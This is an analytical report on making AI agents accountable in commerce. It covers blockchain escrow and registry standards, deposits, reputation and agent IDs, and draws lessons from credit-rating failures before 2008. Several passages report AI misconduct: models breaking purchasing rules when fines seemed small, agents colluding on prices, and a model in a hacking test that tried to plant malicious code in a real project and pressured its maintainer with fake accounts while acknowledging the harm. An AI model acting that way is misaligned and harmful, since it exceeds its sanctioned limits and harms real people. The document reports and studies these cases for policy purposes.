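Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain would supply common parts for such schemes. The escrow standard, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), defines a job with three roles: a client who pays, a provider who does the work and an evaluator who judges it. The client locks the price in a smart contract and the provider submits the work. After that, only the evaluator can approve the work, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even if the work was good.

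The evaluator's decision is final. The evaluator can be a program, an outside party or the client itself. A client that evaluates the work itself could reject good work and recover its money, so a provider might reasonably insist on a different evaluator. The standard warns that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes several ways to corrupt an evaluator. For example, a provider could bribe it or secretly operate it.

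The sample code published with the standard can also give evaluators a financial reason to approve work. If the escrow's operator sets an evaluator fee, the code pays it out of the price only when the evaluator approves the work. With a 5% fee on a $1,000 job, the evaluator earns $50 for approving and nothing for rejecting. Evidence from paid inspection suggests that such incentives can matter. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one team building an evaluator service announced a fixed fee per evaluation, which would remove the bias if the evaluator received it whatever the verdict. Another post there proposes assigning evaluators partly at random, so that clients cannot choose a friendly one. It also proposes that evaluators put up deposits they can lose, though somebody would still have to judge the evaluators before taking their deposits.

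Even an honest evaluator controls only the service fee. In the standard's example of a currency swap, the provider receives the client's capital at the start. If the provider disappears, the client can recover the fee, but none of the listed recovery steps returns the capital. Andy would get $2 back and lose $10. The Agentic Risk Standard tries to cover this kind of loss with an underwriter.

*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested the escrow on a local network and notes that the evaluator can still approve work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund. A provider who wants the approval and a client who wants the refund could then race to have their transaction processed first.

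### 170,000 registrations and few working agents

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) describe the other draft standard, *ERC-8004*, as a way to find agents and decide whether to trust them. It has three public registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients and one for independent checks of their work. The standard does not handle payments, and it leaves slashing to whichever checking system people connect to it. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* gives examples of who might do the checking, including "trusted judges" and participants who put up deposits and rerun the job.

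The identity and feedback registries have been running since early 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registry entry on three blockchains up to May 13. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only a small share had a valid registration file that listed at least one address for using the agent.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
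|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file with at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The feedback would be of little use to a deployer. *AgentValve* (2026), which draws on the same research, reports that more than 98% of the feedback records have no proof of payment or link to a task, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent. A single top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's score above 90. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting feedback at between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. The flagged reviewers may not all be fraudulent, because the method looks for accounts first funded by the same source, and a legitimate platform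 could fund many users' accounts. But even a much lower rate of coordination would be a serious problem when fake reviews are this cheap.

The registry for independent checks was not running on any of the three blockchains by May 13, so its judges had not been tested in real use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. No comparable independent study of *ERC-8183* in real use seems to have appeared yet, so it is unclear how often its evaluators approve bad work or reject good work.

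## Can a penalty reach an agent that can be copied or replaced?

An agent has no assets to lose, so a forfeited deposit can change its behavior only through the people who run the provider. If the provider of the furniture maker's purchasing agent loses $5,000 because the agent paid an unlisted company, someone there has to notice the loss, find out why the agent made the payment and decide what to change. The provider could retrain the model, test the agent for longer before each release, require approval for its payments, or withdraw it.

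This can go wrong in several ways. A fix may cost more than the $5,000. The engineers may never find the cause, or managers whose bonuses depend on sales may release the next version anyway. The provider may also not control the model, because it rents it from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which loses nothing when the provider forfeits a deposit. Contracts usually cap the developer's liability at twelve months of fees, so a provider that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000, however many deposits it lost.

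A provider that rents its model can still switch to another, and models can differ widely in how often they follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under the same conditions. The models followed an environmental rule between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a provider would have to run its own tests.

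Rewriting the agent's instructions is less dependable. When employees pressed the assistant to break the rule, a standing instruction to obey the law regardless raised compliance by 76 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but by only 7 points for Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash. A limit on permissions, such as having the payment system reject every payee not on the approved list, prevents this mistake whichever model the provider rents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists similar restrictions, including cutting off an agent's tools or excluding it from a market, as penalties in their own right, and these work even if the agent is indifferent to them.

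### Telling a model about the fine

A provider could also tell the agent about the deposit. Only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how models respond to penalties, and none seems to have used a deposit that the provider would lose.

Okamoto and colleagues ran the most direct test. Each model had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner, and a regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. In some runs the instructions mentioned a fine of $2,400 with an unlikely audit, and in others a fine of $7,200 with a likely one. The researchers treat the unlikely audit as a 20% chance and the likely one as an 80% chance, which makes the expected fines $480 and $5,760.

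When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Adding the small fine made seven of the twelve comply less often. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large. The other five models stayed at 100% in this comparison, although the paper's introduction claims that information about penalties reduced compliance in every model. The small fine reduced compliance more when the instructions described the regulation neutrally instead of giving an order. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 then fell from 93% to 40%.

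Some models apparently applied the deterrence condition, p × B ≥ g, on the company's behalf and found that the fine was too small. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after a daycare introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. An agent that learns of an inadequate deposit might likewise treat it as permission to break the promise. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions. The provider loses little, since the deposit is meant to influence its managers anyway.

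Other information mattered more than the fine. With the neutral wording and the small fine, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. These percentages come from one type of purchase and at most 25 runs per combination, and the models were not the most capable ones of 2026.

Researchers have imposed penalties on AI agents in market games, with mixed results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents run competing firms. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, but a system that monitored the market and enforced published sanctions cut the severe cases to 5.6% of runs. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026)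 reports that fines imposed by an AI "Warden" generally had little effect in a different pricing game. Those fines came to only a few percent of profits, which may explain part of the difference.

The form of a fine may matter as well as its size. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on an economic model of cartels in which a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A deposit that pays out a fixed amount has a similar weakness.

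Models also respond to penalties and payoffs in ways that people do not. In a game where players contribute to a shared pot, people gave about twelve tokens more in the final round when they could punish each other, while AI agents gave slightly less, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the units of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. Doubling a stated fine could therefore change a model's behavior for reasons that have little to do with money. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that threats and tips of up to a trillion dollars had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy on hard exam questions, though they used older models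 and did not test whether the models followed rules.

### A real victim, and the same attack rate

An agent might ignore money but hold back if it had evidence that someone would get hurt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

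The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation and gradually added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As the evidence increased, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the attack rate did not fall, and the model continued the attack in every run even with all the evidence included. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

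Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they answered that the attack would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in a test. A model can therefore correctly describe the consequences of an action and still take it, so a provider cannot rely on telling its agent about a deposit to restrain it.

The incident also shows that several organizations can share control of an agent. Anthropic trained the model, but AISI turned on internet access and ran the model without safeguards. If the maintainer had lost money, a penalty on AISI would have encouraged it to restrict the agent's access, but only a penalty on Anthropic would have encouraged better training. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these tests, without having lost a deposit.

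### Why cheap names weaken reputation

A penalty also fails if the provider has disappeared or come back under another name by the time it arrives. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem among internet users, who could cheat somebody, drop their username and freely return as newcomers. Other users could not tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer.

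Friedman and Resnick modeled a large group of players who repeatedly meet random partners. Cooperation can survive if established players treat every newcomer badly for a while. Anyone who changes names must go through this again, but honest newcomers suffer too. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement could produce much more cooperation as long as players could change names freely and sometimes made mistakes. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers at once, though it would keep out those with little to gain from joining. They also suggested a free pseudonym that each person could obtain only once. For AI agents, a deposit is somewhat like the entry fee and an official ID is somewhat like the pseudonym.

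### A good reputation can make cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for AI agents. It describes the agent as choosing, though in practice the provider usually makes the choice. In the model, reputation has a level, which is how good the ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Good work gradually raises the level, and a steady flow of jobs builds maturity. The amount of business an agent attracts depends on both. In the paper's numerical examples, it equals the square root of their product, with each measured from 0 to 1, so an agent with perfect ratings but only 4% of full maturity attracts 20% of the maximum business.

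Each period, the provider either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money that customers have entrusted to the agent. If it cheats, it loses its deposit, pays the cost of restarting and begins again with almost no reputation. It stays honest if

this period's honest profit + the future value of its reputation ≥ the money it can take − its deposit − the cost of restarting + the future value of a new name

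The condition becomes simple when reputation changes so slowly that the provider's income stays constant. Let v be the customers' money it handles each month, f its fee and t the share it could steal. Let k be the deposit as a share of v, and a the monthly cost of tying up a dollar. R is the cost of restarting, N the value of a business under a new name, and β what a dollar next month is worth today. The provider stays honest if

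(f − a × k) × v ÷ (1 − β) ≥ (t − k) × v − R + β × N

This example scales parameters used by Gatta and colleagues to an agent that handles $100,000 a month. The provider earns a 6% fee, could steal 70% of the money and would pay $5,000 to restart under a new name, after which it would handle only $1,000 a month. A dollar next month is worth 90 cents today, and each dollar of deposit costs 3 cents a month. With no deposit, honest work is worth $6,000 ÷ 0.1 = $60,000. Cheating is worth $70,000 − $5,000 + $540 = $65,540, where the $540 is the value of the smaller business after the restart.

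| | No deposit | $10,000 deposit | $30,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | $60,000 | $57,000 | $51,000 |
| Value of cheating once and restarting | about $65,500 | about $55,500 | about $35,500 |

Without a deposit, the provider cheats. But if its agent had a short record and handled only $20,000 a month, honest work would be worth $12,000 and cheating about $9,500, so the provider would stay honest. Cheating becomes more profitable than honest work at about $44,600 a month. A deployer who chose the agent with the longest and best record could thus be choosing the one whose provider had the most to gain from stealing. But if the provider could steal only half the money, honest work would be worth more than cheating at every level of reputation.

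A deposit of about $7,900 is enough to keep the $100,000 agent's provider honest. If the provider did not care about future business, it would have to post about $60,800. A deposit larger than necessary burdens honest work, and the $30,000 deposit costs the provider $900 a month, or 15% of its fees. A larger deposit may also lower quality, an effect this simplified case leaves out. In the full model, the provider spends money on good work to win future business, and a larger deposit makes that business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues prove that for a provider that always stays honest, a larger deposit never raises the best level of effort and may lower it. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and suggest paying a return on the money while it is locked up.

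The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that a cheating provider always loses its deposit. If the provider in the worked case had to restart but lost its deposit only half the time, the necessary deposit would rise from $7,900 to about $27,300. If the chance of losing it were below about 30%, no deposit would be large enough, because increasing the deposit would reduce the value of honest work faster than the value of cheating. For comparison, the coded promises in the earlier customer-service tests caught only 18% of violations when used with ordinary records. If the deposit earned a return that cut the cost of locking up a dollar from three cents a month to half a cent, the 30% minimum would fall to about 5%.

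### Copies, mergers and updates

A dishonest plumber who changes names is still one person and can do only one job at a time. But Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that an agent can split into different versions, run as many identical copies or merge with another agent, and that it may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Copies of an agent can quickly take on more work than its deposit covers. The $10,000 deposit in the worked case is enough for an agent that handles $100,000 a month. If the provider ran ten copies under the same name and accepted $1 million of work before anyone adjusted the deposit, it could steal $700,000 and lose $10,000. Gatta and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the deposit always grows with the business. If 1,000 identical agents run under separate names and one pays the wrong company, the other 999 probably have the same fault, but their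 ratings and deposits don't change.

A provider could hide an agent's broken promises by merging that agent with one that has a clean record and keeping only the second one's name. Someone would have to decide which record the merged agent inherits and whose deposit pays for its mistakes.

An update can change an agent's conduct without changing its name. If a provider replaced the most compliant model that Okamoto and colleagues tested with the least compliant one, the rate of violations under their test conditions would rise from 10.5% to 56.5%. Customers would still see the old model's ratings. A registry could reset an agent's record after every major update, but this would discourage improvements, because a provider would lose its reputation by switching to a safer model. Keeping the old record visible and marking which model earned each part of it would probably be better.

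### IDs that lead to a person or company

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues including Hendrycks and Wu of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety propose IDs that connect each agent to a legally responsible person or company. The proposal came out of an August 2026 workshop. A provider or user would register an agent with an independent registry and receive an identifier that works like a license plate. Strangers could not tell from it who was responsible, but they could ask the registry to trace the agent. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, including its underlying model, test results and permissions. The ID system would track the earlier agents from which copies and merged versions descend.

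An ID could make restarting more expensive for cheats without tying up an honest provider's money. In the worked case, raising the cost of restarting from $5,000 to just over $10,500 would keep the provider honest without a deposit. If the ID linked a provider's past violations to its next agent, customers might well stay away long enough to cost the provider that much. Existing blockchain registries for agents do not have this effect because they do not require a link to a verified person or company.

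The main objection to agent IDs is privacy. Records of what an agent buys and whom it contacts can reveal a lot about the person using it, especially if one registry holds all the records. Hadfield and colleagues reply that ID systems should collect little data and that checks should depend on the risk. For a small purchase, a seller might ignore the ID or only confirm that one exists, while a bank could ask who authorized a large transfer. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent caused harm.

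This is a reasonable answer for ordinary business, though people would have to trust the registry to keep the data safe and resist improper demands for it. It also leaves a conflict between privacy and reputation. The proposal uses "pairwise" identifiers, which normally means that each business sees a different identifier for the same agent, so businesses cannot combine their records. But then a business that the agent has cheated cannot use the identifier to warn the next one. The registry would have to publish violations itself without revealing whose agent was responsible.

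IDs would help outsiders less. A bank can refuse an agent without an ID, but Hugging Face had no chance to ask OpenAI's agents for one before they broke in. An ID requirement for renting computing power might have helped to trace them sooner, and Hadfield and colleagues suggest one for renting AI chips. Criminals would still look for suppliers that didn't require IDs.

An ID could also lead to a company with no money. A provider that could form a new company for a few hundred dollars could change its legal identity almost as easily as its agent's name. Letting agents run their own companies might make this easier. Argentina's Congress is considering a proposal to allow it, and Delaware introduced a similar one in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues warn that businesses could use legal personhood for agents to evade liability. A registry could protect against this by requiring each new company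 to post a deposit or name an owner who accepts personal liability, as construction sureties often do.

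## Why did credit ratings fail?

A rating, unlike a deposit or a verified owner, is supposed to help a deployer avoid risky agents. Investors have used ratings to avoid risky bonds for more than a century, and economists have closely studied what went wrong with those ratings before the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. S&P's grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades to D for default. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades into finer steps. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and traders call the rest junk.

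To rate an ordinary company, analysts study its debts, profits and prospects, and a committee decides the rating. S&P and Fitch base it on the chance of default, while Moody's bases it on the expected loss, which also depends on how much investors would recover. The company that issues the bond usually pays the fee, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and investors can read the rating for free.

### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

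Mortgage securities need a different method because no single borrower repays them. A bank puts thousands of mortgages into a pool and sells bonds that it repays from the homeowners' monthly payments. It divides the bonds into slices called tranches. The top tranche is repaid first, and the bottom tranche takes the first losses. A pool of risky mortgages can therefore have a safe top tranche, as long as losses don't reach it.

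The tranches rated BBB were hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, part of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report for the US government, describes how banks solved this problem. They bought BBB and other low tranches from many mortgage pools, put them into a new pool and divided that pool into tranches too. The result was a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies rated most of it AAA because they believed that if one mortgage bond failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

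A simplified CDO shows how much depended on that belief. Suppose it holds 100 mortgage bonds of equal size, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The top tranche has first claim on 80% of the pool's value, so it loses money only if more than 20 bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump. Each bond has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise, so its overall chance of default is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%). But a slump would cause around 32 defaults, so the top tranche has almost a one-in-ten chance of a loss. An analyst who estimated every bond's chance of default correctly could still be wrong about the top tranche's risk by a factor of millions.

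The New York Times (2008) followed a pool of $338 million in second mortgages to risky borrowers, which Goldman Sachs put together in the summer of 2006. Moody's and S&P rated the pool's safest slice AAA on August 17, 2006. As the housing market slumped, Moody's cut the slice to the lowest investment-grade level on August 16, 2007, and to junk that December.

This was not an unusual case. According to a statement at a commission hearing, reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. Only four American corporations had that rating at the time of the hearing. The mortgage securities were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them were later downgraded. A downgraded bond has not necessarily defaulted, but investors had bought these because they did not expect to worry about downgrades or defaults.

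### What changed when borrowers began to pay

Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

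S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. That lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings of the other bonds should have risen too.

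But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, and issuers might have given it more information once they became its customers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones. The 1974 evidence therefore shows that who pays affects ratings, but not that charging issuers made corporate ratings less useful.

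The evidence from mortgage securities is more damaging. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, asked whether agencies gave more favorable ratings to their bigger clients. They studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, nearly all of them European, and paired each deal with each agency that rated it, which gave them 1,404 pairs. For each pair, they added up the business the issuer had brought to that agency in the surrounding twelve months.

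Efing and Hau compared how different agencies treated the same issuer, so a bank's general reputation could not explain the results. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P $157 billion of securities to rate over the whole period and Fitch $89 billion, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave each agency $164 billion. They also adjusted for late mortgage payments, guarantees and other signs of risk.

The study combined the ratings of a deal's tranches into one number, using the extra interest investors typically demanded for each grade. The average deal's ratings implied 0.10 percentage points of extra interest. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business cut this by about 0.04 points, or 41% by the study's calculation. The favoritism was stronger for deals with many tranches and during the 2004–2006 boom.

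Part of this relationship could run the other way, since a bank might send more business to an agency whose methods happened to suit the bank's securities. Either way, the agency that gave higher ratings got more of the business. An agency also typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, much as the evaluator in the sample code for Ethereum's escrow earned a fee only for approving the work.

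According to the chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, with most of the increase coming from complex products. In its later lawsuit against S&P, the US Justice Department cited a 2004 memorandum that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria.

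### Shopping among honest agencies

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond independently, and each is equally likely to rate it one step too low, exactly right or one step too high. If the issuer asks all three and publishes only the highest rating, which is called rating shopping, the published rating will be two-thirds of a step too high on average. The issuer gains nothing by shopping if the bond is so simple that the agencies always agree. But if it is so complex that their errors are three steps instead of one, the published rating will be two steps too high on average.

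Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modeled this effect in 2009 and concluded that more complex securities would lead to more ratings shopping and more inflated ratings. Investors could correct for the inflation if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked. In a 2012 model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, agencies can also inflate ratings deliberately. They are more likely to do so when many investors take ratings at face value, and during booms, when an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed. Competition among agencies can worsen the problem in their model because it gives issuers more agencies to choose from.

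Shopping alone does not explain the CDO market well, however. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. If issuers had been hiding bad opinions, the tranches with one rating should have done worse. The agencies also adjusted their results upward when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. Under this practice, which economists call catering, an issuer doesn't need to hide a bad opinion because the stricter agency will match the more generous one.

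Politicians and investors often proposed more competition as a cure for poor ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this idea on ordinary corporate bonds, using the growth of Fitch, a minor agency that expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the first and second halves of the sample, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

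Becker and Milbourn studied how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed with Fitch's market share in each industry. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, the ratings rose by the equivalent of one step for about one firm in five, or one in nine after adjusting for each firm's finances. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

Where Fitch had a small market share, firms that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment-grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so the ratings were much less useful to investors for telling good borrowers from bad ones.

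One objection is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that the agencies' work had deteriorated. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a later re-examination, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. It is therefore unsettled whether competition made corporate ratings worse.

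Becker and Milbourn's explanation is similar to Klein and Leffler's account of reputation. If a new rival is going to take a third of an agency's future business, the agency's good name is worth less, so it has less reason to protect that name by rating carefully. On this view, a regulator that licenses more raters could weaken their main incentive to be honest.

### When analysts overruled their own model

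The commission found that the CDO models were badly wrong because mortgage bonds turned out to be highly correlated. It also concluded that agencies and banks had too often let mathematical models replace judgment. The banks that sold CDOs seem to have believed the models too. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the greatest losses partly because they had kept top-rated tranches for themselves, which is hard to explain if everyone knew the ratings were false.

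But judgment made the ratings worse. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they could compare the share that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA.

The researchers first checked the agency's model against their own standard simulation, and the results were similar, with a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation between the model's results and the final ratings was only 0.49. The agency had adjusted the share rated AAA upward in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment, including downward ones, added 12.1 percentage points.

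The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth of CDOs by this measure, the model would have rated 42.6% of the average deal AAA, and the agency rated 69.4% AAA. On a $1 billion CDO, that difference is $268 million of debt rated AAA that the model would have rated lower. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero.

Griffin and Tang found that features that could have justified the analysts' adjustments, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, did not explain them. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, a result that remains in the published version (Griffin and Tang 2012). If the analysts had been using real information that the model lacked, these CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

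The agency also failed to follow its published standards, which set the default risk it would accept for each grade. Only 1.4% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met its AAA standard, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang (2009) estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, eight steps lower, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

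The agency's errors mostly went in the direction its clients wanted. These results do not prove that anyone there was dishonest, and they come from only one agency, whose model was too optimistic about housing even before adjustments. Issuers could run the agency's software before asking for a rating, so they could design a CDO to pass and knew in advance when they would need an exception.

### Rules that made investors need the grade

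The number of mortgages was one obstacle to investors doing their own checking, even for the large institutions that bought most of these bonds. The New York Times said rated mortgage securities appealed to investors because they could buy them without knowing anything about the underlying loans.

Regulation was another reason. Many pension funds and money market funds could hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers needed less capital if the bonds they held had better ratings. In June 2008, at least 44 rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings, according to a count cited by Efing and Hau. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that agencies were therefore selling "regulatory licenses". If so, an issuer would pay for a rating even if investors learned nothing new from it, because the rating allowed them to buy the bond.

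A high rating could greatly reduce the capital that a US life insurer needed to hold against a security. Efing and Hau report charges that range from 0.4% of a security's value for the best ratings to 30% for the worst. An insurer with $100 million in mortgage securities would therefore need $400,000 of capital at one end of the scale and $30 million at the other. An insurer choosing between two AAA bonds also has a reason to buy the one that pays more interest, which is often the riskier one, and would not want an agency to correct its rating.

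Other buyers wanted AAA ratings even though no rule required them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes foreign investors who wanted debt almost as safe as US government bonds that paid slightly more. AAA mortgage securities seemed to offer that.

Partnoy's argument explains the demand for AAA ratings better than it explains which securities got them. Efing and Hau found that agencies favored their larger clients, which the rules do not explain. Corporate bonds were subject to many of the same rules, and their ratings did not collapse in the same way. Reliance on ratings probably made the other faults more profitable and much more harmful, but it seems unlikely to have caused the failure alone.

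### What the agencies got right

Corporate ratings have a much better record than structured-finance ratings. If Becker and Milbourn are right, competition raised corporate ratings by only one step for about one firm in five, while the AAA tranches that Griffin and Tang studied were rated eight steps too high on average. Companies publish accounts, thousands of them borrow, and some default every year, so an agency regularly finds out how accurate its ratings are.

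Mortgage ratings also had some value. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) finds that, over ten years, lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs still defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. An investor who wanted to know only which of two bonds was safer could have learned something from their ratings. But a pension fund that could buy only safe bonds needed a grade to mean the same level of risk for every type of bond, which a correct ranking does not ensure.

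The agencies deny that they sold their opinions. Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, pointed out in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the company had published warnings about risky mortgages and had steadily demanded more protection against losses between 2003 and 2006. Griffin and Tang note that an SEC examination of more than two million emails found only a few embarrassing ones. But Senate investigators released internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

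Executives at both agencies had long argued that reputation mattered more to them than any single fee. This is plausible for corporate bonds but was less plausible for CDOs, because the fees were growing quickly and nobody could tell a good rating from a bad one until house prices fell.

Making investors pay for ratings would not remove all bias. An investor who owns a bond does not want it downgraded, while one who has bet against it does. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes a study in which raters favored the position of the investor paying them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice. An investor-paid agency also has trouble charging for a rating once its subscribers have shared it.

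Evidence on accuracy is mixed. A study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, cited by Efing and Hau, found that Rapid Ratings, a subscriber-paid agency, was quicker and more accurate than Moody's. The results of the 2014 study of the original switch favored issuer-paid agencies. Lucas (2023) points out in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the reward for inflated ratings does not create a reward for accurate ones. An agency paid the same fee whatever rating it gives could still save money by doing poor work.

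### Reform left the payer in place

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power over credit rating agencies and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The act addressed regulators' reliance on ratings, which Partnoy had criticized, but Insurance Journal reported that it did little about issuers paying for their own ratings.

The Senate approved a stronger proposal by Senator Al Franken for a board that would choose which agency rated each new mortgage security or similar product. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, but it could no longer have shopped around or rewarded a generous agency with its next deal. The final Act ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

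Having a board assign rating work would have solved only half the problem that Lucas describes. If the board assigned work at random, an agency would keep its share however carelessly it worked. The board would need to give more work to agencies with better records, and the Senate investigators recommended that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy. Such a ranking might work well for corporate bonds, but in 2006 it would have done little to separate agencies on top-rated mortgage securities, because nearly all of them would have had excellent records.

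Lawmakers had gone further with auditors than with rating agencies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act severely limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Those companies still pay for their own audits, but experiments on other kinds of inspection have tested what happens when the company being inspected doesn't pay the inspector.

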